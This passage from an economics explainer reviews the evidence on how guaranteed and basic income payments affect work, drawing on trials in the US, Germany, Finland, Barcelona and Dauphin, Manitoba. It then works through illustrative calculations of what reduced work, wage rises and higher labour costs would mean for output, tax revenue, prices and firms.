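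*Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found no statistically significant change in the number of days worked in the first year of the experiment, although its stronger reward for working would be expected to lead more people to take jobs. VATT, the Finnish institute where two of the three researchers worked, points out that no realistic national policy could increase that reward by as much. The result fits the European Commission's finding that the share of pay lost to tax and reduced benefits has little effect on whether recipients move into work. But the experiment also weakened the pressure to look for work, which could have cancelled out the effect of the stronger reward.

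Barcelona's city council ran a trial of a payment that fell as household income rose. According to IZA, a German institute for labour research, the trial was aimed at vulnerable households in poor neighbourhoods. Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos Morilla, in *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* (2025), found that after two years recipients were 22 per cent less likely to work than controls. This is a relative change, so if 50 of every 100 controls had a job, about 39 of every 100 recipients did. The relative fall in the OpenResearch study was about 6 per cent.

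Verlaat and colleagues explain that withdrawing the payment reduces the reward for taking a job or working longer. In their trial, employment fell less among households whose payments shrank more slowly, which is some direct evidence of this. Slower withdrawal also cut the government's cost per euro of benefit by two-thirds. However, withdrawal may not explain the whole difference from the American result. The fall in employment in Barcelona seems to have come mainly from parents, who may have used the money to spend more time caring for their children, and a payment without withdrawal could also have let them do that.

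The American government's trials of negative income taxes, which ran between 1968 and 1980, guaranteed poor families an income for three to five years and withdrew it at various rates as their earnings rose. *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income* (Gibson, Hearty and Craig, 2020) lists estimates from several researchers. In two analyses that pooled the American trials, men who headed households worked 5 to 7 per cent fewer hours a year than the controls. The fall was 17 to 21 per cent for second earners, most of them wives, and 13 to 17 per cent for women who headed households. A Canadian trial of the 1970s, which also offered payments to everyone on a low income in one Manitoba town, found smaller falls of 1, 3 and 7 per cent for the same three groups.

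In the American experiments, men worked roughly 90 to 120 fewer hours a year, or about two hours a week, a slightly larger drop than in the OpenResearch trial. Wives may have cut back more because their families could more easily do without the second wage. Women spent more time on domestic tasks, and men spent longer looking for work. Teenagers also worked less. In Seattle and Denver, boys worked about 4.6 fewer hours a week, and young people were 11 per cent more likely to finish high school.

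These trials had serious faults. Vivalt and colleagues mention errors in the random assignment, families who dropped out at different rates, and systematic misreporting of income. A family whose payment shrank as its earnings rose had a reason to underreport those earnings, which would make the fall in work look larger than it was.

### Dividends and lottery wins

Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Unlike any trial so far, it is permanent and universal, but it is small, at $1,606 in 2019. Bernhard and colleagues cite a study by Jones and Marinescu that found no effect on employment and an increase of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. Another study, cited by Corinth and Mayhew, found that people worked less, with an income elasticity of up to −0.18 for married women and about −0.15 for men and single women. An elasticity of −0.15 means that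 10 per cent more income reduces work by 1.5 per cent.

Even if Alaskans responded exactly like the OpenResearch recipients, the effect would be hard to see. In that trial, $11,400 a year reduced employment by 3.9 percentage points. In proportion, a $1,606 dividend would reduce employment by about half a point for someone living alone, and four dividends might reduce it by about 2 points for a family of four. Alaskans also spend the money locally, which may create jobs that hide part of any fall. A trial with a thousand recipients spread over two states would not pick up that effect.

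Lottery wins can be much larger. Corinth and Mayhew cite a recent American study in which winners reduced their earnings by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, and a smaller response in Sweden, with an elasticity of −0.17. The American figure is about three times the 16 cents per dollar by which OpenResearch recipients reduced their individual earnings. The two are hard to compare, because a lottery winner receives the money all at once and may spend it over decades. Researchers usually cannot see how winners spread their spending, so they assume that people divide a windfall fairly evenly over the rest of their lives, and compare each year's fall in earnings with that year's share of the prize.

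Vivalt and colleagues used their own recipients to test the assumption that people spread such money over their lifetimes. A 30-year-old who did so would spend only about a tenth of it during the trial, or $95 a month. The $1,800 fall in yearly income would then be a loss of about $1.58 for each dollar spent. That makes no sense for people who also raised their spending by about $300 a month, on a survey measure that probably understates the increase. They saved hardly any of the money and seem to have treated it as money to spend each month. Vivalt and colleagues find that, allowing for this, their results are broadly in line with the lottery studies.

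Lottery players also tend to have higher incomes than the people a guarantee would mainly help, and richer winners cut their earnings more than poorer ones. The OpenResearch trial found the same pattern in its low-income sample, where households above the poverty line reduced their income more than those below it.

### The pandemic unemployment supplement

Americans received extra unemployment benefits in 2020 and 2021 only while they were out of work, so the payments were not an unconditional income, though advocates and critics of basic income sometimes treat them as a national trial. Corinth and Mayhew report that Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit from March to July 2020, and $300 a week from December 2020 to September 2021, though some states stopped earlier.

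A woman who had earned $21,000 a year, or about $404 a week, might have received around $200 a week in ordinary unemployment benefits. The $600 supplement raised that to $800, so she would have lost $396 a week by going back to her job. With the $300 supplement, she would have lost $96. If ordinary benefits replace half of people's pay, benefits with the larger supplement exceeded the old pay of anyone who had earned less than $1,200 a week, and benefits with the smaller one exceeded the old pay of anyone who had earned less than $600. Many people were in this position because the shutdowns hit restaurants and hotels hardest. She would have kept a UBI of $600 a week when she returned to her old job, giving her $1,004 in total, so she would always have gained by working.

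The supplement therefore combined an income effect with a substitution effect even stronger than under a top-up guarantee, where a low-paid job at least leaves income unchanged. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of the states that ended the supplement early, which found some evidence that it had slowed the recovery in employment. They warn that the effect is hard to isolate because vaccines, school reopenings and other benefits were changing at the same time. Whatever its size, the effect is weak evidence of how people would respond to money they keep when they take a job.

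Research on ordinary unemployment insurance, which stops when a person finds work, supports the same distinction with better data. A review of 52 studies, cited by Vivalt and colleagues, implies that raising the benefit by 10 per cent increases unemployment by about 3 per cent. The OpenResearch recipients got about $220 a week more than the controls, close to an ordinary unemployment benefit for someone on their pay. Yet their average spell without work was about 10 per cent longer, 8.6 months against 7.8. Vivalt and colleagues judge this increase clearly smaller than the unemployment insurance studies would imply. One likely reason is that recipients kept all the money when they found a job.

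### Why the results differ

| Trial or event | Payment | Who received it | Change in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, US, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month for three years, kept in full | 1,000 low-income adults | Employment −3.9 points; 1–2 fewer hours a week |
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for three years, kept in full | 107 adults living alone | Employment −0.3 points (margin about ±5); 1.3 fewer hours a week, not significant |
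| Finland, 2017–18 | Equal to the old benefit, kept after finding work | 2,000 people on benefits | No significant change in days worked in the first year |
| Barcelona | Shrank as household income rose | Low-income households | 22% less likely to work after two years |
| US negative income tax trials, 1968–80 | Guarantee for 3–5 years, shrank as earnings rose | Poor families | Hours −5 to −7% (men), −17 to −21% (second earners), −13 to −17% (female heads) |
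| Alaska's dividend | $1,606 in 2019, permanent | Every resident | Employment unchanged in one study, lower in another |
| American lottery wins | Large sums | Winners | Earnings down 52 cents per dollar of unearned income |
| Pandemic supplement, US | $600, later $300 a week, lost on taking a job | Unemployed people | Some evidence of a slower return to work |

The results broadly follow the distinction between income and substitution effects. Employment fell by between zero and 4 percentage points where people kept the payment in full, and by more in Barcelona, where the payment was withdrawn as people earned more. Employment rose where a payment went only to people with jobs. Vivalt and colleagues report that Paycheck Plus, which tested a larger tax credit for low-paid workers in New York and Atlanta, raised employment by a little under 2 points. But withdrawal does not explain all the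 differences, since men in the negative income tax trials cut their hours by hardly more than the OpenResearch recipients did.

The length of a trial could bias the result in either direction. A recipient who knows that the money will end in three years may keep a job that she would leave if the money were for life. But under a temporary negative income tax, people lose less income by taking time off during the trial than they would afterwards, so they may take more of it then. To check, the Seattle and Denver organisers enrolled some families for 20 years. Among husbands and second earners, work fell no more than in the shorter trials, but it fell more among single parents. Gibson and colleagues cite a study that traced Seattle participants 40 years later and found them 3.3 per cent less likely to be in work than the controls, with incomes $1,800 a year lower. A few years out of work may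 do lasting damage, or the trial's early faults may have left the two groups different from the start.

The effect also depends on who gets the money. In the OpenResearch trial, the falls in work seemed larger for people in their twenties, people without degrees and people without children, and larger in Texas than in Illinois. Living costs are lower in Texas, so the money went further there, and jobs were growing faster, so leaving one may have felt less risky. These comparisons are exploratory, and Vivalt and colleagues do not treat them as proof of what caused the differences. Recipients in poorer countries often work more. In *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2026), Crosta, Karlan and colleagues pooled 114 studies of 72 programmes and found that labour supply rose on average, though the range for the change in hours worked includes zero.

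Studies of the same policy sometimes reach different results only because they use different data. Parents of a child born in December receive the American child tax credit a year earlier than parents of a child born in January, and Corinth and Mayhew describe two studies of this difference in timing. One found that mothers' employment fell by six percentage points within three months of the birth. The other used tax records and found no response.

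### Why the reviews disagree

Corinth and Mayhew report that employment rose by 0.8 percentage points on average across the 30 randomised American pilots with published results, but fell by 3.2 percentage points on average in the four pilots with at least 500 recipients.

Most of the pilots were too small to measure an effect of that size. The standard error of a difference in employment between two groups is roughly

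√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the employment rate and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Half of the pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and the median control group had 175 people. With about 53 per cent of people in work, the formula gives 5.5 points, so a pilot of that size could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 11 points. If 37 per cent of participants drop out, which was the average, the standard error rises to 7 points. The 30 results range from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20, with a standard deviation of 8.4. Most of that spread is what chance would produce even if the true effect were the same everywhere.

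The average of 0.8 gives each pilot the same weight. Weighting the pilots by number of recipients gives a fall of about 0.4 points. Nearly a third of all recipients were in Los Angeles, where 55 per cent of the original sample dropped out. Without that pilot, the weighted average is a rise of about 1.1 points. Because leaving out one flawed trial changes its sign, the average is poor evidence for either side. Corinth and Mayhew recognise this weakness and advise caution in using any of the pilots to predict the effects of a national scheme. Even the best pilots took place during or soon after the pandemic, and all of them were temporary.

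Landry includes only randomised trials with large samples, similar dropout rates in the treatment and control groups, and a published analysis plan, which excludes the Los Angeles study. Four trials qualify: OpenResearch, Compton in California, Chelsea in Massachusetts, and Baby's First Years, which paid new mothers $333 a month. He pools their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and finds that a typical payment reduces work by about half an hour a week and causes about one person in a hundred to stop working. He concludes that the effect on work is minimal.

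Three of Landry's trials are also among Corinth and Mayhew's four largest, so the choice of trials explains only part of the gap. Replacing Los Angeles with Baby's First Years in their figures would make the average fall 2.5 points instead of 3.2. The rest of the gap comes mainly from how Landry weighted the trials, and perhaps from the estimates he used for each one.

The payments also ranged from a few hundred dollars a month to $1,000, and an elasticity adjusts for this difference. Landry's employment elasticity is −0.11, and the average for Corinth and Mayhew's four largest pilots is −0.18. Suppose 60 per cent of a group have jobs and a payment raises the group's income by 40 per cent. Landry's elasticity implies that employment falls by 2.6 percentage points, and Corinth and Mayhew's implies that it falls by 4.3. These results are closer than the two reviews suggest, and much of the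 remaining disagreement is about whether to call a fall of that size minimal.

Other reviews are less useful on this question than their titles suggest. Gibson and colleagues found little evidence of large reductions in employment, but they did not grade the quality of the studies. *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty-related outcomes in high-income countries*, which *Campbell Systematic Reviews* published in 2024, rated 25 of its 27 studies at high risk of bias in at least one respect. It combined results only for financial well-being, physical health, life satisfaction and mental distress, so it provides no overall estimate of the effect on work.

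Landry's estimate also covers only one adult in each household. Other household members cut back on work in the OpenResearch and Compton trials, though apparently not in Chelsea or Baby's First Years. When they do, counting only the recipient can miss nearly half of the lost earnings. In the OpenResearch trial, the loss was 16 cents for the recipient and 29 cents for the whole household.

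## What a smaller labour supply would do to output, taxes and wages

Most people who received unconditional money in the trials kept working, though recipients worked a few per cent less on average. How much this reduction matters depends on what the lost hours would have produced, how much tax they would have raised, and whether employers would have to pay more for the remaining hours.

### What the missing work is worth

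Suppose a guaranteed income leads recipients to cut their work by 5.5 per cent, in line with what Vivalt and colleagues found in the OpenResearch trial. Suppose also that recipients earn 20 per cent of all wages and that wages make up 60 per cent of national output. If pay reflects what people produce, output falls by

0.055 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.0066

or about 0.7 per cent. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would make that up in four months, although it would stay on a slightly lower path. If firms later cut their investment to suit the smaller workforce, the loss would approach 1.1 per cent. If everyone cut their work by 5.5 per cent, and not only the people who earn a fifth of wages, it would start at 3.3 per cent.

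These figures overstate the harm, because people who work less gain free time. If a cleaner gives up an hour that pays $15, or $11 after tax, she presumably values the free hour at $11 or more, so she is no worse off. The government loses the other $4 in tax, and that loss falls on everyone else. Economists who assess benefits therefore look closely at lost tax revenue.

Bernhard and colleagues estimated this loss in the German trial. The payments reduced employers' spending on each recipient's labour by about €145 a month. Recipients lost only €54 of that in take-home pay, and nearly all the rest would have gone to the state as income tax and social insurance contributions. Including a small increase in unemployment benefit, the government lost about €94 a month per recipient. The researchers put the loss at roughly 7.5 per cent of the €1,200 payment, so each euro of basic income would cost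 the state a little under €1.08. Because the tax data covered only 99 recipients, the true figure could range from a gain of €37 a month to a loss of €225.

The American results imply a similar cost. Households in the OpenResearch trial lost about 29 cents of other income for every extra dollar they received. If the government would have taken a quarter of that lost income in tax, it lost about 7 cents of revenue per extra dollar.

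### Why lost work costs less after automation

In the warehouse example, an hour of packing was worth $16 before the robot arrived and at most $9 afterwards, so a packer who stopped work would reduce output by much less. Similarly, if automation cut wages from 60 to 20 per cent of a country's output, the 5.5 per cent fall in work by the same fifth of wage earners would reduce that output by about 0.2 per cent instead of 0.7.

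Korinek and Juelfs go further and ask who should stop working first. They imagine a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally and can share out both work and income. The planner gives everyone the same income, because an extra dollar does most good to whoever has least. A person should work only if

w × F_ℓ × u′(c − c₀) > v′(1)

Here w is her productivity, F_ℓ is what a unit of labour adds to output, and c − c₀ is everyone's spending above subsistence. The left-hand side is the satisfaction people would get from what she produces, and v′(1) is the satisfaction she loses by giving up her first bit of free time. Since everyone values free time equally in this model, the people with the lowest productivity should stop working first.

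In the earlier invented example, subsistence costs $600 a month and v′(1) is 0.8. With those figures, if the country can give everyone $3,000 a month, anyone whose work adds less than $6 an hour should not work. If output doubles and everyone has $6,000, the threshold rises to $13.50. Machines can therefore push people below the threshold both by making the country richer and by lowering what an hour of labour adds.

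Korinek and Juelfs accept that incentives and missing information would prevent any government from carrying out this plan. The most productive people would work the longest hours for the same income as everyone else, so they would have every reason to hide their abilities. But a UBI leads people to leave work in roughly the same order without anyone having to measure productivity, because a flat payment matters most to people in the lowest-paid jobs, which makes them the most likely to leave.

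Current pay is an imperfect guide to the value of work, because a 22-year-old who leaves a low-paid job may be giving up experience that would have made her more productive at 30. This makes the OpenResearch results concerning, since work seemed to fall more among people in their twenties.

### What changes in a national scheme

Trial organisers do not tax recipients to fund the payments, but a government would have to, and the tax would weaken the incentive to work even for people who gain nothing from the scheme. Suppose it pays every adult $12,000 a year and funds this with an extra 25 per cent tax on earnings. A woman on average earnings of $48,000 pays $12,000 and receives $12,000. She is no richer, so there is no income effect, but what she keeps from an hour's work falls from $24 to $18. If people work 3 per cent less for each 10 per cent fall in hourly pay after tax, she cuts her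 hours by 7.5 per cent.

If everyone did the same, the tax would raise only $11,100 a person. To pay the full $12,000, the government would have to raise the rate to about 27 per cent, which would reduce work a little more.

Output would also fall a lot if better-paid people worked slightly less. In the example at the start of this section, recipients earned a fifth of wages, and their 5.5 per cent cut in work reduced output by 0.7 per cent. If higher taxes led the people who earn the other four-fifths to cut their work by just 1.4 per cent, the loss would double. The unconditional trials contain no evidence on this because they did not raise anyone's taxes.

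A permanent scheme would also affect decisions that a three-year trial barely influences, such as whether to go to university and when to retire. If everyone were eligible, people might be influenced by what their neighbours did, and employers would have to respond.

### The town where everyone was eligible

The closest thing to a test of universal eligibility took place in Dauphin, Manitoba, a Canadian town of about 9,000 people. From 1975 to 1977, the Mincome experiment offered every resident a negative income tax. It guaranteed a family of four $19,500 a year in 2014 Canadian dollars, about half the median household income, and reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. About a fifth of residents received money at some point, and the rest knew they could if their income fell.

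The organisers also enrolled families scattered across other Manitoba towns on the same terms, and a control group. Calnitsky and Latner's *Basic Income in a Small Town* compares the three groups by the share of households with any wages in an average month.

| Group | Two years before | During the experiment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dauphin (147 households) | 75.3% | 60.6% | −14.7 points |
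| Scattered recipients (45) | 78.0% | 66.4% | −11.6 points |
| Controls (100) | 79.0% | 75.7% | −3.4 points |

Participation fell by 11.3 points more in Dauphin than among the controls. Among scattered recipients, who received the same payments but lived among people who didn't receive them, it fell by about 8 points more than among the controls. Calnitsky and Latner attribute the remaining 3.1 points to the community. People may find it easier to leave a job when their neighbours have the same choice. One young married man said he had joined Mincome because "everybody else was". So few scattered families took part that the true community effect could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of 1.

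Few people said they had joined in order to work less. Of 322 who gave reasons, about 11 per cent gave one that suggested less work, usually that they could not find a job, were ill or old, wanted to study, or had a family to care for. Single people and the young accounted for a disproportionate share of the fall.

The 11.3-point estimate is probably too high for a typical recipient. In Dauphin, 39 per cent of the households were over 50, against 13 per cent of the controls, and some Dauphin recipients would have retired during these years anyway. The comparison also includes only families that stayed enrolled to the end, and a family whose earnings rose had less reason to stay.

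Even at face value, the fall from about 75 to 64 per cent is a loss of roughly 15 per cent of working households among recipients. If recipients were a fifth of the town, Dauphin lost about 3 per cent of its workforce, not 11 per cent. The payments also came from outside Dauphin, so local workers did not face a new tax to fund them.

### Models of national schemes

Economists use models of the whole economy to include the taxes and choices that trials leave out. *Quantifying the Effects of Basic Income Programs in the Presence of Automation* (Hansak, 2023) adds robots to such a model of the United States. In the model, employers can install a robot instead of hiring a worker without a degree, but jobs that require a degree cannot be automated, so going to college partly insures workers against automation.

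Hansak then replaces income tax and unemployment benefits with a negative income tax that guarantees 60 per cent of median income. If the median were $50,000, the guarantee would be $30,000 a year, two and a half times the $12,000 UBI. The budget balances only if everyone loses 65 cents of each dollar earned. In the long run, output falls by about 20 per cent. The share of people with degrees drops from 31 to 23 per cent, because the guarantee already protects people against job loss and high taxes reduce the reward for studying. Workers without degrees cut their hours by almost a quarter, and unemployment rises from 7 to 8.1 per cent.

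The loss is about 30 times the 0.7 per cent in the earlier example because the guarantee is far larger, the tax falls on everyone, and young people change their education as well as their hours. The loss is smaller with a smaller guarantee. If the guarantee is below about 30 per cent of median income, people work more than before, but only because the scheme is less generous than the benefits it replaces.

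Hansak's findings on robots are less secure. In the model, the robots' share of jobs falls from 35 to 34 per cent, because more people without degrees compete for jobs, so employers can fill vacancies easily and have less reason to automate. But in the first years firms invest about 8 per cent more in robots. When Hansak assumes that people adjust their hours less in response to pay, the share of automated jobs ends up higher than it started for most sizes of guarantee, though output still falls.

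People entering the workforce after the change would be worse off by the equivalent of 14 per cent of their lifetime spending, yet a majority of those alive when it was introduced would vote for it. The model also assumes that workers never save, which makes a public guarantee more valuable to them than it would be to people with savings.

Other models that Hansak reviews differ even on the direction of the effects. Daruich and Fernández include the skills people build up and parents' influence on their children's prospects, and find mostly losses for younger households and future generations. When they raise the risk of losing a job, as automation might, a UBI can bring gains. Luduvice finds that output and capital grow because households save more as a precaution, and that people work only slightly less. Lopez-Daneri finds that a negative income tax can increase hours worked. The results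 depend heavily on which benefits the scheme replaces and which tax pays for it, so no single model can serve as a forecast.

### Why a guarantee might raise wages or lower them

Claim 5 says that employers will raise pay to keep their workers. The simplest argument for it is that workers are worth more when they are scarce. In the bakery example, the fifth baker adds $120 a day and the sixth adds $90, so six bakers competing for work would each be paid $90. If a guaranteed income lets one of them retire, each of the other five is worth $120 a day to the bakery, and rival bakeries will bid their pay up towards that. Each would then gain up to $30 a day on top of the guarantee.

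Korinek and Juelfs call this a multiplier effect, and they prove that it holds in a competitive market where all workers are alike. It also works in reverse, so if a government cuts benefits, people have to work more and wages fall. They suggest that this may help explain why cutting benefits appeals to some owners of capital. But in their proof the extra income comes from new technology that raises output, not from a tax, and they prove only that wages rise, not by how much.

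A guaranteed income could also strengthen workers' bargaining position. Green (2023), in *Basic Income and the Labour Market*, describes the hope that a basic income would give workers something to fall back on when they demand higher wages and better conditions.

The opposite fear is that employers will pay less because the state makes up the difference. Calnitsky (2016), in *When Poverty Disappears*, traces this fear from Speenhamland, an eighteenth-century English system of poor relief that critics blamed for letting employers pay less than people could live on. In 1971 Ed Schreyer, the premier of Manitoba, wanted the experiment partly to find out whether a guaranteed income would lead employers to hold back pay rises.

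Calnitsky argues that the fear applies to payments that people receive only if they work, such as the American tax credit. Someone who can keep the money without a job can refuse low pay. The payment must also be large enough, since a UBI of $100 a month would not let anyone quit. According to BIEN's summary of his later article, Calnitsky warns that a basic income could help employers if it replaced other parts of the welfare state and left people less secure.

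Even with an unconditional payment, though, theory does not settle the matter. Bernhard and colleagues built a model in which unemployed people receive job offers at random and bargain with employers over both pay and conditions, such as flexible hours or interesting work. If an extra euro were worth the same to everyone, a basic income would have no effect on the bargain. But a euro matters most to people who have little. In one version of the model, each extra euro of basic income b changes the total value of what a worker gets, counting the basic income, her pay and her conditions, by

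α + (1 − α) × γ × b^(γ−1)

where α is her bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and γ, which is below 1, measures how quickly the value of extra money falls. Take γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, and scale the model so that the tipping point is €1,000 a month. With a basic income of €250, an extra euro makes the worker €1.50 better off, because being unemployed is now much less frightening and she can bargain harder. With a basic income of €4,000, an extra euro makes her only 75 cents better off, and the employer gains the other 25 cents.

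In this version of the model, pay falls by one euro for each extra euro of basic income, because workers take their gains as better working conditions. A fall in wages would therefore not prove that employers had gained at workers' expense. The tipping point comes when pay reaches zero, and beyond it workers would pay to have a pleasant job. The researchers call their model deliberately stylised, and this part is hard to match to a real workplace.

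In the German trial, neither recipients nor employers seem to have gained much at the other's expense. Recipients did not use the security of the payments to look for better jobs. They sent about one application every six months, compared with one and a half in the control group, and spent less time searching. They were slightly happier with their working conditions, but the difference was within the margin of error. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that recipients, not their employers, kept the benefit of the money. But the trial had 107 recipients in a country of more than 80 million, so no employer had any reason to change its pay scales, and the researchers warn that a national scheme could have different effects.

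### What happened to pay in Dauphin

In Dauphin, employers did have a reason to respond, since anyone they wanted to hire could claim the guarantee. The Mincome staff sent a questionnaire to every business in the town and in seven control towns in November 1974, before the payments began, and again in August 1975, about nine months into the programme. The answers sat in boxes, unanalysed, until Calnitsky digitised them.

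| | Dauphin | Control towns |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay in advertised jobs | up 22% | no change |
| Median hourly pay of new hires | up 18% | up 12% |
| Firms that had received job applications | 54%, then 42% | about 55% both times |
| Average number of new hires per firm | 1.94, then 1.10 | 1.41, then 1.39 |
| Weekly hours of new hires | down 3% | up 4.5% |

The pattern is what a shortage of workers would produce. If business had been slack, firms would have hired fewer people but had no reason to offer more money. One employer complained that Mincome was "just spoiling people rotten". Another, with 40 staff, said that applicants were unwilling to train at reduced pay.

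The evidence is still thin. Only 19.5 per cent of the questionnaires came back with usable answers, although the rate was similar in Dauphin and elsewhere. Firms with no vacancies or new hires skipped the questions about pay, so the medians rest on even fewer answers, and Calnitsky gives no margins of error. Compared with the control towns, advertised pay rose by 22 points but the pay of new hires rose by only 6. Calnitsky prefers the advertised figure because it covers the four weeks before the survey, after employers had had time to adjust, whereas the figure for new hires goes back four months. However, firms may not have paid what they advertised. Some of the increase could also have come from recipients spending their money in local shops, which would then have needed more staff, though that would not explain why applications fell.

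These results, which Calnitsky published in *The employer response to the guaranteed annual income* (2020), remain the only direct evidence from a rich country on how employers react when a whole town has a guaranteed income. They favour claim 5.

### How far wages would rise

A simple formula shows what the size of a wage rise depends on. Suppose a guarantee reduces the amount of work people want to do by s per cent at current wages. Higher pay then brings some of them back and leads employers to hire fewer. If each 1 per cent rise in pay brings back E_S per cent more work and cuts hiring by E_D per cent, the two sides balance when

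wage rise = s / (E_S + E_D)

E_S is the elasticity of supply and E_D is the elasticity of demand. If s is 5.5 per cent and E_S is 0.3, the result depends heavily on how easily employers can do without workers.

| | Demand elasticity 0.5 | Demand elasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in pay | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| Final fall in work | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Change in total wages paid | +3.2% | −3.4% |

An elasticity of labour demand of 0.5 might suit a care home that cannot look after its residents with fewer staff, and one of 3 might suit a warehouse that can buy another robot. In the care home, higher pay brings back much of the lost work, so a trial with scattered recipients would overstate the eventual fall in work. Carers as a group earn more than before despite working less, and they pay more tax on their wages. In the warehouse, pay barely rises and total wages fall.

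The tension between claims 1 and 5 depends on the elasticity of demand for labour. If machines can easily replace workers, as claim 1 assumes, that elasticity is high and a smaller labour supply raises wages only a little. The packers' pay cannot rise above the $9 an hour that the robot costs, however many of them leave.

The formula also casts doubt on the larger of the two figures from Dauphin. If the town lost about 3 per cent of its workforce and the elasticities were 0.3 and 0.5, pay would rise by a little under 4 per cent. The 6 per cent figure is not far from that, particularly if the people who left came mostly from low-paid jobs. For pay to rise by 22 per cent, the two elasticities would have to add up to about 0.14, which would mean that employers and workers hardly reacted to pay.

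The value of s also depends on who receives the money. If recipients do only a fifth of the work in a particular job market, a 5.5 per cent cut in their hours reduces total hours in that market by 1.1 per cent, and pay rises by 1.4 per cent with the lower demand elasticity. Pay would rise more in low-paid markets, where most workers might be recipients. The formula also leaves out changes in the rest of the economy. In Hansak's model, workers without degrees supply less work in total, but their pay falls. This happens because so many people skip college that graduates' output becomes scarce, and the price of what other workers produce drops by about 8 per cent.

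Workers displaced by machines could also lower pay by more than a guaranteed income raises it. In the warehouse town, 100 packers replaced by the robot moved into cleaning, and cleaners' pay fell from $16 to $11 an hour. If a guaranteed income then led 5.5 per cent of the 200 cleaners to stop work, pay for the remaining 189 would rise only to $11.55.

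## What happens when employers raise pay to keep workers

Suppose a guaranteed income leads employers to raise low pay by 7 per cent, roughly the rise calculated above for a care home that can't manage with fewer staff. If pay makes up 30 per cent of a firm's costs, its total costs rise by 0.30 × 7 = 2.1 per cent. If the firm passes on the full increase, its prices also rise by 2.1 per cent. If households spend 20 per cent of their budgets at firms like this one, the cost of living rises by 0.20 × 2.1 = 0.42 per cent.

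Price rises of that size would reduce the value of a guaranteed income very little. Someone living only on a $12,000 UBI would pay about $50 more a year for the same things. A shop assistant who earns $20,000 on top of the UBI would pay about $134 more, but her pay would rise by $1,400 before tax. An accountant who spends $60,000 a year and gets no rise would pay $252 more, about 2 per cent of the UBI.

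The assumed 20 per cent is probably high. *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (Dube and Lindner, 2024), a survey of research from many countries, puts the share of income that people spend on goods and services made mainly by low-wage workers at 5 to 7 per cent. With those shares, living costs rise by 0.1 to 0.15 per cent. But the calculation leaves out pay rises at the firm's suppliers. In the extreme case, if every worker in the country got 7 per cent more, wages were 60 per cent of output, and nobody produced more than before, prices would rise by 4.2 per cent and the $12,000 would buy about $480 less. A government could raise the payment in line with prices, but taxpayers would then bear the loss. Borrowing to fund the guarantee would also add to total spending, which could push prices up further.

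### Ways to absorb the cost

Firms have other options besides raising prices. A café might have costs of $1 million a year, including $300,000 in pay for 15 part-time assistants on $13,000 each and five supervisors on $21,000 each. Sales of $1,050,000 would leave the owner a profit of $50,000. A 7 per cent pay rise for everyone would cost $21,000 a year.

| Response | What it would mean in the café | Who bears the cost |
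|---|---|---|
| Lower staff turnover | Five fewer leavers a year, at $1,500 each to replace, save $7,500 | Nobody |
| More output per worker | The same staff sell $30,000 more, of which ingredients take 30 per cent | Staff, if they have to work faster |
| Higher prices | Prices rise 2 per cent and customers buy as much as before | Customers |
| Smaller gaps between pay grades | Only the assistants get the rise, which saves $7,350 | Supervisors |
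| Lower profits | Profit falls by 42 per cent | The owner |
| Fewer jobs | The café cuts one or two of its 20 jobs | Workers who lose their jobs |

Strong evidence shows that higher pay reduces turnover. Of 14 studies that Dube and Lindner reviewed, 12 found that fewer workers left their jobs after a minimum wage rose. There is plenty of turnover to reduce. *Turnover, Prices, and Reallocation* (Zipperer 2022) reports that more than one in five low-wage workers change jobs, or move into or out of work, every three months. But a guaranteed income may itself lead more people to quit. If it raised the number of workers leaving the café from 20 a year to 25, and the pay rise brought it back to 20, the owner would have spent $21,000 to keep turnover at the previous year's level. She would be better off than if she had refused the rise, but she would have no savings on turnover, compared with the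 year before, to offset its cost.

Output per worker also seems to rise with pay. Dube and Lindner cite studies that found gains in farming and at a large American retailer, and a study of nursing homes that found patients' health and safety improved after low-paid staff earned more. In Germany and the United States, some small, inefficient firms closed after minimum wages rose, and their workers moved to more productive firms. Customers of the closed firms lose some choice. Workers may lose too. Restaurant managers in Alabama and Georgia said they would respond to a higher minimum wage by setting tighter performance standards. Workers with a guaranteed income could more easily refuse to work under those standards.

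Customers usually bear most of the cost of higher pay through higher prices. In most of the studies that Dube and Lindner reviewed, firms passed on the whole increase in labour costs. The most complete accounting comes from Hungary, where the government raised the minimum wage by about 60 per cent. Customers bore roughly 80 per cent of the cost and owners about 20 per cent. Local service businesses took in more money after they raised their prices, but manufacturers' revenue fell, because exporters were competing with foreign firms whose wages had not changed and largely could not pass on their costs.

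Dube and Lindner found that people who already earn somewhat more than a new minimum wage often get a smaller rise too. Firms rarely cut higher earners' pay to cover the cost of raising the lowest wages. In the café, a supervisor earns 62 per cent more than an assistant. If only the assistants get the 7 per cent rise, the difference shrinks to 51 per cent. Some supervisors may then decide that the extra responsibility isn't worth it, and the owner may have to spend part of the $7,350 she saved to keep them. Some American employers have also reduced health insurance, which by one estimate offset 9 to 16 per cent of low-wage workers' gains. An employer who raises pay to keep workers has less reason to cut their insurance than one who raises it to obey the law.

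Profits fall modestly in most studies, though researchers disagree about how much. Estimates for the same American retailer range from a 5 per cent rise to a 16 per cent fall, depending on the method. An owner with thin profits can't cover much of a raise out of them for long. If the café's owner could earn more than the remaining $29,000 elsewhere, she might close it.

How many jobs a pay rise costs in a competitive market depends on the elasticity of labour demand, which was 0.5 for the earlier care home and 3 for the warehouse. The standard formula shows where such figures come from. The elasticity is

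(1 − s)σ + sη

where s is labour's share of costs, σ measures how easily the firm can replace workers with machines, and η measures how strongly customers react to prices. Let s be 0.3 and η be 0.5. For a care home with a σ of 0.5, the elasticity is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5, so the 7 per cent rise costs 3.5 per cent of its jobs. For a warehouse with a σ of 4, it is 2.8 + 0.15 = 2.95, and the same rise would cost about a fifth of the jobs.

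### Why the employer's power over wages matters

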